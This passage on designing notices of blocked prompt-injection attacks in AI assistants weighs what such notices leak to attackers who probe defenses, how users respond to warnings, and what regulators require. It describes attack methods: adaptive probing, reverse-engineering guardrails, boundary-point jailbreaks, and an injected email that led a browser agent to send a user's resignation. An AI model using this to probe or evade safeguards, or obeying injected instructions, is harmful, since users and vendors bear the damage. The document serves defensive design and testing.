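In an indirect attack, the notice goes to the victim, so whoever sent the twelfth email never sees the panel beside the victim's summary. To learn from the vendor's notices, the attacker has to open an account with the same assistant, send test emails to that account and ask for summaries. Each of these emails is a probe, an input that an attacker submits to learn how a defense reacts.

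Probing works because a vendor usually protects many accounts with the same classifier, so an email that gets through on the attacker's account will probably get through on others. It works less well if the target's employer uses stricter settings, or if the defense also checks whether the recipient has exchanged email with the sender before.

Probes are also risky for the attacker, because the vendor may detect them before any victim receives the finished attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company can imitate techniques it observes in real attacks in its own tests and improve its defenses.

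### How many bits a notice gives away

Information theory offers a way to compare notices by how much an attacker could learn from each. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A probe with *n* possible results reveals at most log₂ *n* bits, so a verdict of "blocked" or "not blocked" reveals at most one. A notice that names one of eight defenses, or none, has nine possible results and reveals up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

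| What the attacker can see after a probe | Possible results | Maximum per probe |
|---|---|---|
| The same response whether or not a defense reacted | 1 | 0 bits |
| Whether the product blocked the probe | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of eight defenses blocked it, or that none did | 9 | 3.2 bits |
| A suspicion score from 0 to 99 | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Which of 200 words triggered the block, or that none did | 201 | 7.7 bits |

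The verdict reveals less when the attacker can predict it. If the product blocks 95% of an attacker's probes, the verdict reveals only about 0.29 bits on average. If eight defenses each account for an equal share of those blocks, a notice that names the defense reveals about 3.1 bits, eleven times as much. An attacker who fails almost every time has the most to gain from learning which defense blocked the probe. But if a single defense makes nearly all the blocks, naming it adds very little.

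Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate this kind of leak to the cost of an attack. Their formula for the minimum number of queries is:

*N* = log₂(1/ε) / *I*

Here ε is the error rate the attacker will accept, and *I* is the number of bits each response reveals about what the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack will work. The formula overstates the minimum number of queries in the extreme case where responses are perfectly reliable yes/no answers. One such answer settles a yes/no question, but the formula gives seven for an error rate of 1%. It is still useful for showing that doubling the bits revealed per response halves the number of queries needed.

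Their experiments on seven language models support that relationship. Attackers who could see only the text of the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who could also see the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text needed about a hundred, and those who could see the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. Only attackers who adapted to each response benefited fully from the extra information, while those who used fixed wording needed far more queries.

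Kaneko and Baldwin tested direct attacks, such as jailbreaks and attempts to extract a hidden system prompt, on models from 2024 and 2025. They did not test notices, so their results give reason to expect that detailed notices would help attackers but don't show how much. Attackers can also exploit a bare verdict. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues got past some of the strongest classifiers in commercial use by learning only whether each query had been flagged.

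### What OpenAI's automated attacker gains from detail

OpenAI has built an attacker of its own to find weaknesses in the agent that operates its Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, so it improves by learning from its successes and failures. It works in a loop:

1. The attacker proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent to find out how it would behave if it encountered that injection.
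3. The simulator returns a trace, which is a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.

In one attack found this way, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users.

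OpenAI describes the reasoning trace as "richer" feedback than a single pass/fail signal. It doesn't show these traces to outside users, which it says gives its internal attacker an "asymmetric advantage" over real attackers. The post contains no comparison with an attacker that lacks the traces, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Still, the claim fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that attacks take much less effort when the model's reasoning is visible.

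A notice can give away part of this advantage. A message that one email is missing is close to a pass/fail signal. But an assistant that describes an attack in its own words, as Claude Code may do, could mention which sentence looked suspicious or why it didn't comply. An attacker testing attacks on their own account would then have a short version of the trace. This is another reason to use a fixed message from the product as the main notice.

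### Which details help whom

A vendor can decide whether a detail belongs in the notice by considering what an honest user and an attacker would each do with it.

| Detail | Value to the user | Value to an attacker | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which item is missing from the answer | The user can open it or check with the sender | Confirms the block | Notice |
| What to do next | Prevents both panic and neglect | Almost none | Notice |
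| That the item seems to contain hidden instructions | Explains why it may look normal | Rules out other causes, such as a bad link | Notice |
| Which action the software stopped | The user can end the task and check the sent mail | Shows that the injection got past earlier defenses | Notice, without the rule that stopped it |
| The phrase that triggered the block | Very little | Shows what to reword | Vendor's records |
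| The classifier's confidence score | Hard to interpret for one item | Shows whether each change brings the attack closer to success | Vendor's records |
| Which defense reacted | Very little | Shows what to work around | Alerts to verified administrators |

Payment companies already sort details in this way. Stripe, which processes online card payments, gives the merchant a code for each declined payment. If the card has expired or the customer has typed the wrong security code, the customer needs to know, because they can fix the problem. If Stripe suspects fraud, or if someone has reported the card stolen, it tells the merchant to show only a generic decline message. A customer whom Stripe wrongly suspects gets little explanation, but they can still call their bank or use another card.

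The sample panel for the twelve-email example passes this test because it gives the arrival time, the likely reason and the advice but leaves out the phrase, the score and the name of the defense. If the vendor varied the word "seems" with the classifier's confidence score for each email, the wording would roughly reveal that score.

The near-miss notice about the attempt to forward password-reset emails needs a small change. An attacker who received it on a test account would learn that the injection had gotten past both the classifier and the model. The phrase "an address you have never used" also hints at the rule that finally stopped it. The user needs to know about the attempted forwarding but not the rule, so the notice could say "another address" instead.

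Other, less obvious parts of the notice can also leak information. The reference number should be random. If its first letter depended on which defense blocked the attack, anyone who collected enough of these numbers could identify the defense. The "Report a mistake" button should not return a detailed verdict on the email, or an attacker could use the vendor's reviewers as a second source of feedback.

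OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, recommends rounding or hiding confidence scores, but warns that attackers can still estimate them by submitting similar inputs and watching for changes. It describes rounding or hiding scores as a fragile defense if used alone.

### Uniform wording

Login pages have long used uniform wording to keep information from attackers. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* recommends one message, "Login failed; Invalid user ID or password", whether the password is wrong or the account doesn't exist. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a list of names and find out which ones have accounts.

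For blocked injections, uniform wording means the user sees the same panel whichever defense caught the email. The user loses almost nothing, because the advice is the same. A missing email, a removed link and a stopped action should still have different, specific messages, since the user has to respond differently to each. OWASP acknowledges that generic login messages can confuse legitimate users, some of whom may give up on the application.

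Besides the wording, an attacker can observe how long a response takes. A login page may respond faster when the account doesn't exist, because the software skips the password check. An assistant's response time could similarly reveal which classifier blocked an attack if one takes a fifth of a second and another takes two seconds. The vendor can prevent this by running all the checks before responding or waiting for a fixed time, but either would slow down every summary. Hiding the name of a defense is probably not worth a delay that users notice.

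### Delay and batching

Delaying notice of an attack is most useful when detecting it did not change the assistant's answer. Suppose the model ignores an injection and summarizes all twelve emails, while a classifier records the attack. If the user's log shows the attack immediately, an attacker with a test account learns that the vendor detected the injection, which the summary would not have revealed. Delaying the log entry by a week makes the attacker wait a week to find out.

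The vendor can use that time to improve its defenses. Gavish explains that Google can make "point fixes" to some defenses by changing their configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. The attack might no longer work anywhere by the time the log entry appeared.

The vendor can delay "Security history" entries only for events that produced no notice, because users must be able to check there immediately whether a notice is real. If the email also contains a phishing link aimed at the user, they need a notice right away, even if that helps the attacker.

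Batching can also reduce how much an attacker learns. An attacker who sends 100 probes and gets a separate verdict on each could learn up to 100 bits. A weekly message that gives only the number of blocked items has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it reveals at most 6.7 bits. But the user couldn't tell from a total which items the vendor had flagged, so they couldn't correct a mistake. The attacker could also send one probe to each of 100 accounts, so that each total would be a verdict on a single probe. A weekly list of the blocked items seems a better compromise, because the user can check it for mistakes and it still delays the attacker.

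### Limits on repeated probes

Rate limits slow probing. In an example from OWASP, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about seven days at one a minute. At that rate, a thousand queries would take about 17 hours and a few dozen less than an hour, so the limit would hardly delay an attacker who gets detailed feedback.

A vendor could limit the detail in its notices rather than how much people can use the assistant. For example, it could show each account the full panel for the first ten blocked items a day and a single line for the rest. An attacker who needed a thousand detailed notices would need 100 days with one account, but only one day with 100 accounts. OWASP therefore suggests setting an overall limit as well as limits for each account, and making it harder to create many accounts.

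The vendor can also look for signs of probing. An attacker refining an injection tends to submit many similar versions. OWASP recommends comparing inputs over a long period, in case the attacker mixes probes with unrelated requests. In email, the versions go to one mailbox, whereas a phishing campaign usually sends much the same email to many people. Microsoft has a preview alert for prompts that resemble reconnaissance, such as attempts to extract an application's instructions. Honest security researchers can produce the same pattern, so the vendor should investigate before it closes an account.

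Limits can also harm the victims of an attack. If a login page limits password attempts, an attacker can lock out the account's owner by deliberately entering wrong passwords. If an assistant stopped showing notices after ten blocked emails, an attacker could use up the limit with ten crude injections and then hide the loss of an important email among the later blocks. Whatever the limit, the user must still learn how many items are missing and be able to find them.

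None of these measures helps much against an attack that works the first time. OWASP notes that attackers can often use standard inputs known to expose weaknesses, with little or no trial and error.

### More detail for verified administrators

Administrators have a better reason than users to know which defense reacted, because they can change its settings or investigate why it keeps blocking genuine invoices. Microsoft's alerts already name Prompt Shields when it blocks a jailbreak attempt.

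However, an attacker can become an administrator by registering a small company and buying a business subscription. A vendor could show new customers' administrators only what ordinary users see, then add detail once it has verified the organization and observed some normal use. Even then, administrators rarely need the exact phrase or score that triggered a block, and support staff can provide those in individual cases.

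Verification also fails if an attacker takes over a real administrator's account. The vendor can reduce the damage by requiring a fresh login before showing detailed records and by logging who has opened them.

### Whether silence hides anything

An obvious objection to this secrecy is that it would keep the information only from honest users. An attacker can send one email to a test account, ask the assistant for a summary, and learn of the block without any notice if the email is missing from the summary.

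The objection is mostly right when an item is missing from the answer. Silence can leave the attacker in some doubt, because a model may omit a harmless email from a summary for other reasons. Suppose that half of an attacker's probes are blocked and that the model leaves out 10% of the rest by chance. Checking whether the email appears then gives the attacker about 0.76 bits of information per probe on average, compared with one bit from a clear notice. The attacker would need about a third more probes to learn the same amount, which is a small burden. Silence would harm the user more than it would hinder the attacker, so the vendor should identify the missing item.

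Outsiders can also learn a lot about how a filter works from its behavior. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* describes collecting a system's inputs and outputs to train a close imitation of its filter. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) reports a way to identify which of four known filters an assistant uses, although it treats identifying a fully proprietary filter as a harder problem. A vendor that relies on a well-known classifier may gain little by leaving the classifier's name out of the notice.

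The objection is weaker when the answer looks normal. If the model ignores an injection, the attacker can't tell from the summary whether a classifier noticed it, but could tell from an immediate log entry. The objection also doesn't apply to the reason for a block. An attacker can infer from a missing email that something stopped it, but not which phrase was responsible or how close the email came to getting through. Withholding information is therefore useful mainly for explanations of blocks and for detections that leave no visible trace.

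### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Security researchers have a more general reason to distrust secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the idea forward to Claude Shannon's maxim that the enemy knows the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applied the principle to machine learning, advising researchers to assume that an attacker knows everything about a defense.

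One argument for openness is that it attracts people who will report flaws. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models hackers who choose which systems to examine. Closed systems are harder to examine, and hackers who exploit flaws usually earn more from them than hackers who report them. The added difficulty therefore discourages more of the honest hackers than of the malicious ones. When there are enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

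The model concerns the secrecy of whole systems, not the wording of individual notices, and it covers only one of several arguments against secrecy. It also assumes that at least some honest hackers can examine an open system at no cost. But it points to a disadvantage of vague notices, which is that they also hinder researchers trying to help. A vendor can offset this by giving researchers in its bug bounty program fuller detail under agreed rules.

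The reply to Kerckhoffs is that a classifier, unlike a cipher, has no short secret key that users can replace if it leaks. A cipher's designers can publish the method because its security depends on such a key. A classifier's mistakes are part of what it has learned. An attacker can find them by probing, and the vendor may have to retrain the classifier to correct them.

Tests against attackers who adapt show how large this problem is. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that defenses which had worked against fixed attacks became much less effective once the attacks could adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two defenses that had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks let through more than 95% of adaptive ones. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), which challenges Kerckhoffs's principle, interprets it as a demand that a system withstand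 "attackers' unhindered probing", and these defenses do not meet that demand.

Hall and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they criticize relying on secrecy as the main protection. Their version of openness doesn't require disclosing every detail. They also point out that people tend to game a measure once they know decisions depend on it, so publishing the measures an AI system uses can make the system less useful. They know of no good parallel to this problem in ordinary computer security.

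A vendor can follow Kerckhoffs's principle for the design and still keep the details of each detection private. It should publish which kinds of defenses it uses and how well they work, as Google does in part, and assume that attackers have read it. It doesn't have to tell every sender of a malicious email why it failed. When it estimates its risk, it should also assume that some attackers will get the private details.

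Deterministic measures, such as never loading outside images, need less secrecy, because an attacker who knows the rule still can't use that route. Attackers can therefore learn little from Gemini's label "suspicious link removed" if a fixed rule removes the links, but more if a classifier judges which links are suspicious.

### Testing whether a notice helps attackers

Vendors don't have to settle this by argument, because they can measure whether a notice makes attacks more successful. Google already does something similar for its defenses. Gavish describes simulated attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs, which Google runs with and without a new defense to get "before and after" results. A vendor could keep the defenses the same and change only the notice:

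1. Set up test accounts with invented emails and files, so that no real user is at risk.
2. Divide the attackers at random into three groups. One group sees only the assistant's answers, another also sees the proposed notice, and a third sees a notice that names the defense and gives its confidence score.
3. Give every attacker the same number of probes, and let them revise their attacks after each response.
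4. Send each attacker's final version to new accounts, where the attacker gets no feedback.
5. Compare how often the final attacks succeed and how many probes the attackers needed.

The group with the detailed notice is included to check whether the test works. If those attackers do no better than the ones who see only answers, the test may be too weak to detect a harmful notice. The attackers must also be able to adapt, because a fixed list of injections would succeed equally often in all three groups, however much the notices revealed.

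OpenAI's automated attacker would be suitable if OpenAI removed the attacker's access to the agent's traces, which would give it more information than any notice could. Some human attackers should take part too, since they may use a notice in ways that an automated attacker doesn't.

The vendor should decide in advance how large an increase it will accept. Suppose 5% of final attacks succeed when no notice is shown. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor needs about 430 independent attackers in each group. Detecting an increase to 7% takes about 2,200 in each group. An automated attacker can provide that many independent runs if each one starts afresh, but a human team probably can't.

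The number of probes allowed also affects the result. The notice may make no difference if the limit is five, because nobody learns enough from so few, or if it is 100,000, because almost everyone succeeds without the notice. The vendor should test several limits, including the one it plans to enforce, and repeat the test after any major change to the model or its classifiers.

If the proposed notice makes attacks more successful, the vendor can remove one detail at a time and test again. It should start with whatever users need least, perhaps the statement that the email seems to contain hidden instructions. It should remove the identity of the missing email last, because users need that most and the attacker can usually work it out from the summary.

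## Checking that users understand and act

A notice can confuse users even if it reveals nothing useful to attackers. No published study appears to have tested notices of blocked attacks in AI assistants. The closest evidence comes from research on browser warnings, emails about passwords and logins, and the permission prompts of AI agents. These results apply only partly, because nearly all of those messages are meant to get people to act, and many blocked attacks require no action from the user.

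### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) found that most people heeded browser warnings about malware and phishing, although security experts have often assumed that people ignore warnings. The study used records of about 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in the spring and summer of 2013. After a malware or phishing warning, people continued to the site between 7% and 23% of the time, depending on the browser and the threat. These warnings were almost always correct.

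Browsers show a warning when they can't confirm a website's identity, which often happens because of a harmless mistake in the site's setup. Firefox users continued past 33% of these warnings and Chrome users past 70%. Akhawe and Felt could not fully explain the gap. One possible reason is that Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

Chrome users also continued more often, and decided faster, when they saw the most common type of identity error. They continued past 82% of those warnings, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates. This fits the idea that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, although the errors may also differ in how worrying they seem.

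When an ordinary page tried to load one item from a dangerous site, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked the item without telling the user. Chrome users ignored between 11% and 25% of malware warnings, depending on the week, while the share for Firefox barely changed. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users did not believe warnings about sites they knew and trusted. If they are right, this supports blocking without a warning when the user loses nothing they asked for.

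Almost nobody looked for more detail. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Few users are likely to open the "Learn more" link in Gemini's banner or the "Details" link in the one-line notice suggested earlier, so the text they see without clicking has to be enough.

Researchers who study browser warnings can measure success by how many users turn back. This doesn't work for notices about blocked attacks, because a user who reads that an unfamiliar email was left out of a summary and keeps working may have understood the notice perfectly.

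### Emails about passwords and logins

When criminals steal passwords from one company, other companies may warn customers who use the same password with them. *What was that site doing with my Facebook password?* (Golla, Wei and colleagues, 2018) examined how people understand these warnings. In an online survey, 180 people each read one of six real notices, rewritten to come from an invented company. Only 21% mentioned a breach at another company as a possible cause, and 19% mentioned reusing a password. Most thought that someone had hacked their account or tried to.

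One of the six was a red bar in the browser with a link to more information. Only 22% of the people who saw it agreed that it explained how to resolve the situation, compared with 81% for an email that included the instructions. The two messages also differed in other ways, but the red bar has much in common with Gemini's banner.

The researchers then wrote a better notice and showed 588 other people either that version or one of 14 variations. The improved notice said that the cause was probably a breach elsewhere and that many people reuse passwords. Only 45% of its readers picked password reuse from a list of possible causes. When the notice mentioned only a "potential security incident", the figure fell to 10%. Clearer wording helped, but a vendor still can't assume that users will understand the phrase "instructions written for your AI assistant" just because it is plain.

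About 90% of the 588 participants said they would change their password, but most of them planned to alter a few characters or reuse another password, which would leave them exposed. Of the 52 who said they would not change it, 25 wanted to check first that the notice was real. Checking first is sensible, but a test that counted only immediate responses would record it as a failure.

Those answers were about an imaginary account, but *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* measured what people did. The researchers told participants that the study was about imagining shapes from different angles, and had them create an account for it. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they had not made, and 26 (22%) changed their password within two days. None of the 110 people who received the same kind of email after their own login changed their password, which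 was the right response.

Seven people said they did nothing because the account had little value. Others found the email suspicious, did not understand it, or gave it little thought. The 22% can't be compared directly with the 90% in the password survey, because the messages and situations differed, but a gap that large is a good reason to measure behavior as well as intentions. Memory is unreliable too, since 48 of the 229 participants could not remember the email, including at least 26 who had opened it.

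Participants did want to hear about problems. Two-thirds wanted a message after suspicious activity, but only 9% wanted one after every login.

### How repetition reduces attention

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly, begins quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings and found a sharp drop in visual processing by the second viewing (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

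Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect over three weeks. They built an app store and asked students to install and rate three apps on their own phones each weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. Each student had passed a quiz on the four permissions, so any later decline was unlikely to come from not knowing the rule.

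The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission messages a day, roughly a third of them for dangerous apps. At the start, they rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After 15 weekdays, students who always saw the same design rejected 55%, while those who saw changing colors, symbols and animations rejected 76%. Attention recovered somewhat after a day without warnings, but not enough to offset the decline.

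A changing design is less suitable for notices of blocked attacks, because users need to recognize a real notice and attackers could more easily forge one if the real ones looked different every time. Sending fewer notices avoids this problem. Even the less accurate classifier in the earlier calculation gave a user only one false alarm every two days, far less often than the students saw warnings. Nobody has measured how fast people stop noticing warnings that arrive at that rate.

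### People supervising AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a controlled test of how well people check what a coding agent is about to do. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran the command, so approving it did no damage.

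Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to argue for its auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a reason to welcome a low refusal rate among humans. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful. They are "testers" in the article but "developers" in a chart caption quoted by software developer Simon Willison, so their experience with coding agents is unclear.

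Other research on permission prompts has reached similar conclusions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In most of those cases users had switched on automatic approval, but in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to decide. For example, a short command to run a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users guessing.

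All of this concerns approvals. In Anthropic's test, the work could not continue until the tester answered, "yes" was the easiest answer, and the dangerous command appeared among many harmless ones. A notice sent after a block requires no answer, because the action has already been stopped. Users might read it more carefully than a permission prompt, because it is rare and explains why part of what they asked for is missing. They might also overlook it, because they can keep working without responding to it.

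The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence that a vendor shouldn't rely on users to stop attacks, but it doesn't show how many people would read a notice or how much the notice would help them. People also don't dismiss everything an agent shows them. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although they approve nearly all individual permission requests.

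Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, came closer to testing notices. They asked 303 people to complete everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that an attacker had already manipulated. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a general statement at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or a dialog that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

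Afterward, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. People said yes or were unsure in 8.6% of cases with the opening statement, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the dialog. The dialog helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the rate from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9% to 15% for reviewing and answering email. The exact percentages may be unreliable because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes, about 100 people per group in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

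Many participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterward, especially if they had seen the reminders or dialogs. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These attacks succeeded, so the study does not show how people respond when told that a defense worked. But a notice of a blocked attack reflects even better on the product than a warning does, so it could easily produce the same unearned trust. A vendor should test for that directly.

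### Questions that reveal misunderstandings

A vendor can start with a small study using a test mailbox of only invented emails. Each participant asks the assistant for a summary of twelve emails and sees the notice that one is missing. Before mentioning the notice, the researcher should ask whether the summary covered everything. Li and colleagues used a similarly neutral question, because asking people about a warning reveals that there was one.

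The researcher can then bring the notice back on screen and ask what it means:

| Question | Good answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Did this email cause you any harm? | Nothing suggests that it did | The user thinks the attacker has their data |
| What is missing from the summary? | One email, which arrived at 9:14 a.m. | The user thinks the summary is complete, or that the vendor deleted the email |
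| What should you do now? | Nothing, unless you were expecting the email | The user changes every password, or replies to the attacker |
| Are the other eleven emails safe? | The notice doesn't establish that | The user trusts everything the assistant didn't flag |

People should first answer in their own words. Golla and colleagues did this in their initial survey and turned the answers into choices for the larger one, so the wrong choices were mistakes people really make. The vendor should also report each question separately, because an average score could hide that a new wording reduces panic but makes more people think the other emails are safe.

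Once the notice is in use, the vendor can ask a small sample of users one or two of these questions when the notice appears. A study summarized on Google Research's *Adrienne Porter Felt* page surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users this way to learn why they had followed or ignored a browser warning. Asking at that moment avoids relying on users' memory, but each question interrupts them again, so no user should be asked often.

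### Comparing two wordings

Answers to questions don't show whether people will act, so the vendor also needs an experiment. It could, for example, compare Gemini's "Some content was excluded for security reasons" with the more specific "This summary covers 11 of your 12 new emails. One looked suspicious, so we left it out."

The vendor asks participants to plan an afternoon using the assistant's summary. The summary leaves out an email that the classifier has wrongly flagged, a genuine delivery update that gives a 5 p.m. deadline for collecting a parcel. The software randomly assigns each participant one of the two messages. The vendor decides in advance that the main measure is the share of participants who find the deadline.

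All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the vendor expects 50% of people to find the deadline with the vague message and wants to be able to detect an increase to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two expected shares, and 7.85 reflects the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives 385 people per group, or 770 in total. Detecting an increase to 70% would take about 90 people per group, while detecting an increase to 55% would take about 1,560.

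Suppose the vendor tests each message on 400 people. 200 people (50%) find the deadline with the vague message, and 244 (61%) find it with the specific one. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 18 points. The specific message is very probably better, though the improvement could be small.

The vendor should also check whether the messages cause harm. Suppose 32 people (8%) open the password settings unnecessarily after the vague message and 48 (12%) do so after the specific one. The confidence interval for this 4-point difference runs from just below zero to about 8 points, so the specific message may cause needless worry or may have no effect. The vendor would need about 880 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference.

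A third group that sees no notice would show how many people find the deadline without help. If 48% do, the vague message is almost useless, even though it accurately reports that something is missing.

A study that lasts several days needs many more recruits. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* recruited 625 people and ended up with 229, mainly because people did not return after the first stage. At that rate, the vendor would have to recruit about 2,100 people to finish with 770.

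Laboratory results can also mislead. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a browser warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. After a successful trial, the vendor should therefore repeat the comparison in the live product. Every version tested there should at least tell users that an item is missing, since they could otherwise miss a real deadline. The vendor must also check that the winning wording does not help attackers.

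### Reports of mistakes

A notice that sends more people to the missing email is an improvement only if the email is harmless. The vendor should therefore repeat the experiment with a missing email that contains a simulated phishing link. A good notice helps people retrieve the genuine delivery update without making them more likely to click the phishing link.

Both versions should include the "Report a mistake" button. The vendor can then count how often people report the harmless email and how often they report the malicious one. If a new wording doubles both numbers, it has made people more willing to press the button but no better at judging emails.

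In the live product, user reports are a poor measure of how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor sends 1,000 notices, 490 about real attacks and 510 about false alarms. Users report 100 of the blocks as mistakes, and 60 of those reports are correct. If the vendor counted every reported block as a false alarm and every other block as a real attack, it would estimate its precision at 90%, when the true figure is 49%. Users would have caught only about 12% of the false alarms.

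The vendor can get a better estimate by having trained reviewers examine, with users' permission, a random sample of blocked items, including ones nobody reported. The sample also helps explain changes over time, because a fall in reports could mean that the classifier has improved or that users have stopped reading the notices.

### Behavior with similar content

A notice may also change what people do the next time they use the assistant. To test this, the vendor can bring participants back a week later and give them another summary that includes a request, supposedly from a supplier, to send payments to a new bank account. The classifier has missed the attack, so no notice appears. The vendor then records how many people open the original email or check with the supplier before approving the change.

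If people who saw a notice the week before check less often than those who didn't, the notice has given them false confidence. If they check more often, it may have taught them something useful, or it may have made them suspicious of everything. To help tell which, the second session should also include an ordinary request from a colleague.

The time users spend on notices matters too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares three ways of controlling an agent. It measures how much necessary work gets done, how many unwanted actions users stop, how many prompts appear and how long users spend on them. Similar measures would show whether a notice prevents a few mistakes but wastes many minutes.

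Participants can't know the purpose of such a study in advance, or they would look for the fake notice. The login study recruited people who had agreed to studies that might involve deception, and told them afterward that nobody had signed in to their account. A vendor should do the same, and should never send a false notice of an attack to a customer's real mailbox.

### Attention over several weeks

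Notices may become less effective as users see more of them. To measure this, the vendor can run a three-week trial in which one group gets a notice every other weekday about a missing email and another group gets none. At the end, everyone receives the near-miss notice about the password-reset emails, with advice to end the task and check the sent mail. The vendor then compares how many people in each group follow the advice.

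The last notice should differ from the earlier ones only in its wording, because the danger is that people will assume they have read it before. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession. When its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. If people overlook the near-miss notice in the same way, the vendor could give urgent notices a different design, as long as that design never changes and users can still check the notices in their security history.

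Records from the live product can show how quickly people close each notice and whether they open the missing item, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task rather than growing trust. Someone who closes a tenth notice within a second may have learned that the missing emails are usually junk, or may have stopped reading the notices.

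The vendor can tell these explanations apart by comparing how quickly users close notices about junk and notices about emails they turn out to need. If users close both kinds quickly, they have stopped reading, and the vendor should start by reducing false alarms.

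## Reporting blocked attacks to regulators and the public

Besides notifying users and administrators, a vendor can report blocked attacks to regulators, other companies or the public. None of the main EU and US laws on security incidents clearly requires a vendor to report an ordinary blocked attack. Most apply only after data has leaked or someone has suffered harm, although a few EU rules also cover serious threats.

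### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of important services, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets similar rules for financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, and the AI Act covers AI systems and models. In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is meant for organizations such as utilities and hospitals, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models.

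| Rule | Does a blocked attack trigger it? | Who has the duty | Whom they must tell when it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 34 | No, because it requires an actual breach | The organization responsible for the personal data | The people affected, and usually a regulator under Article 33 |
| NIS2, Article 23(2) | Only if the attack reveals a significant threat | Providers of important services, including cloud services | Customers whom the threat could affect |
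| NIS2, Article 30 | No, because reports are voluntary | Nobody | National cybersecurity authorities, if an organization chooses to report |
| DORA, Article 19 | Only if it reveals a significant threat, and then only as advice to clients | Financial firms | Their regulator after a major incident, and clients who could be affected |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Not if a classifier catches it, but a near miss is debatable | Manufacturers of products with software | A national response team, the EU's cybersecurity agency and affected users |
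| AI Act, Articles 55 and 73 | No, because a serious incident requires actual harm or a violation of rights | Providers of the most capable models and of high-risk systems | The EU's AI Office or national authorities |
| CIRCIA | No, and the final rule was still pending in November 2026 | Critical infrastructure organizations | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| SB 53 | No | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services |

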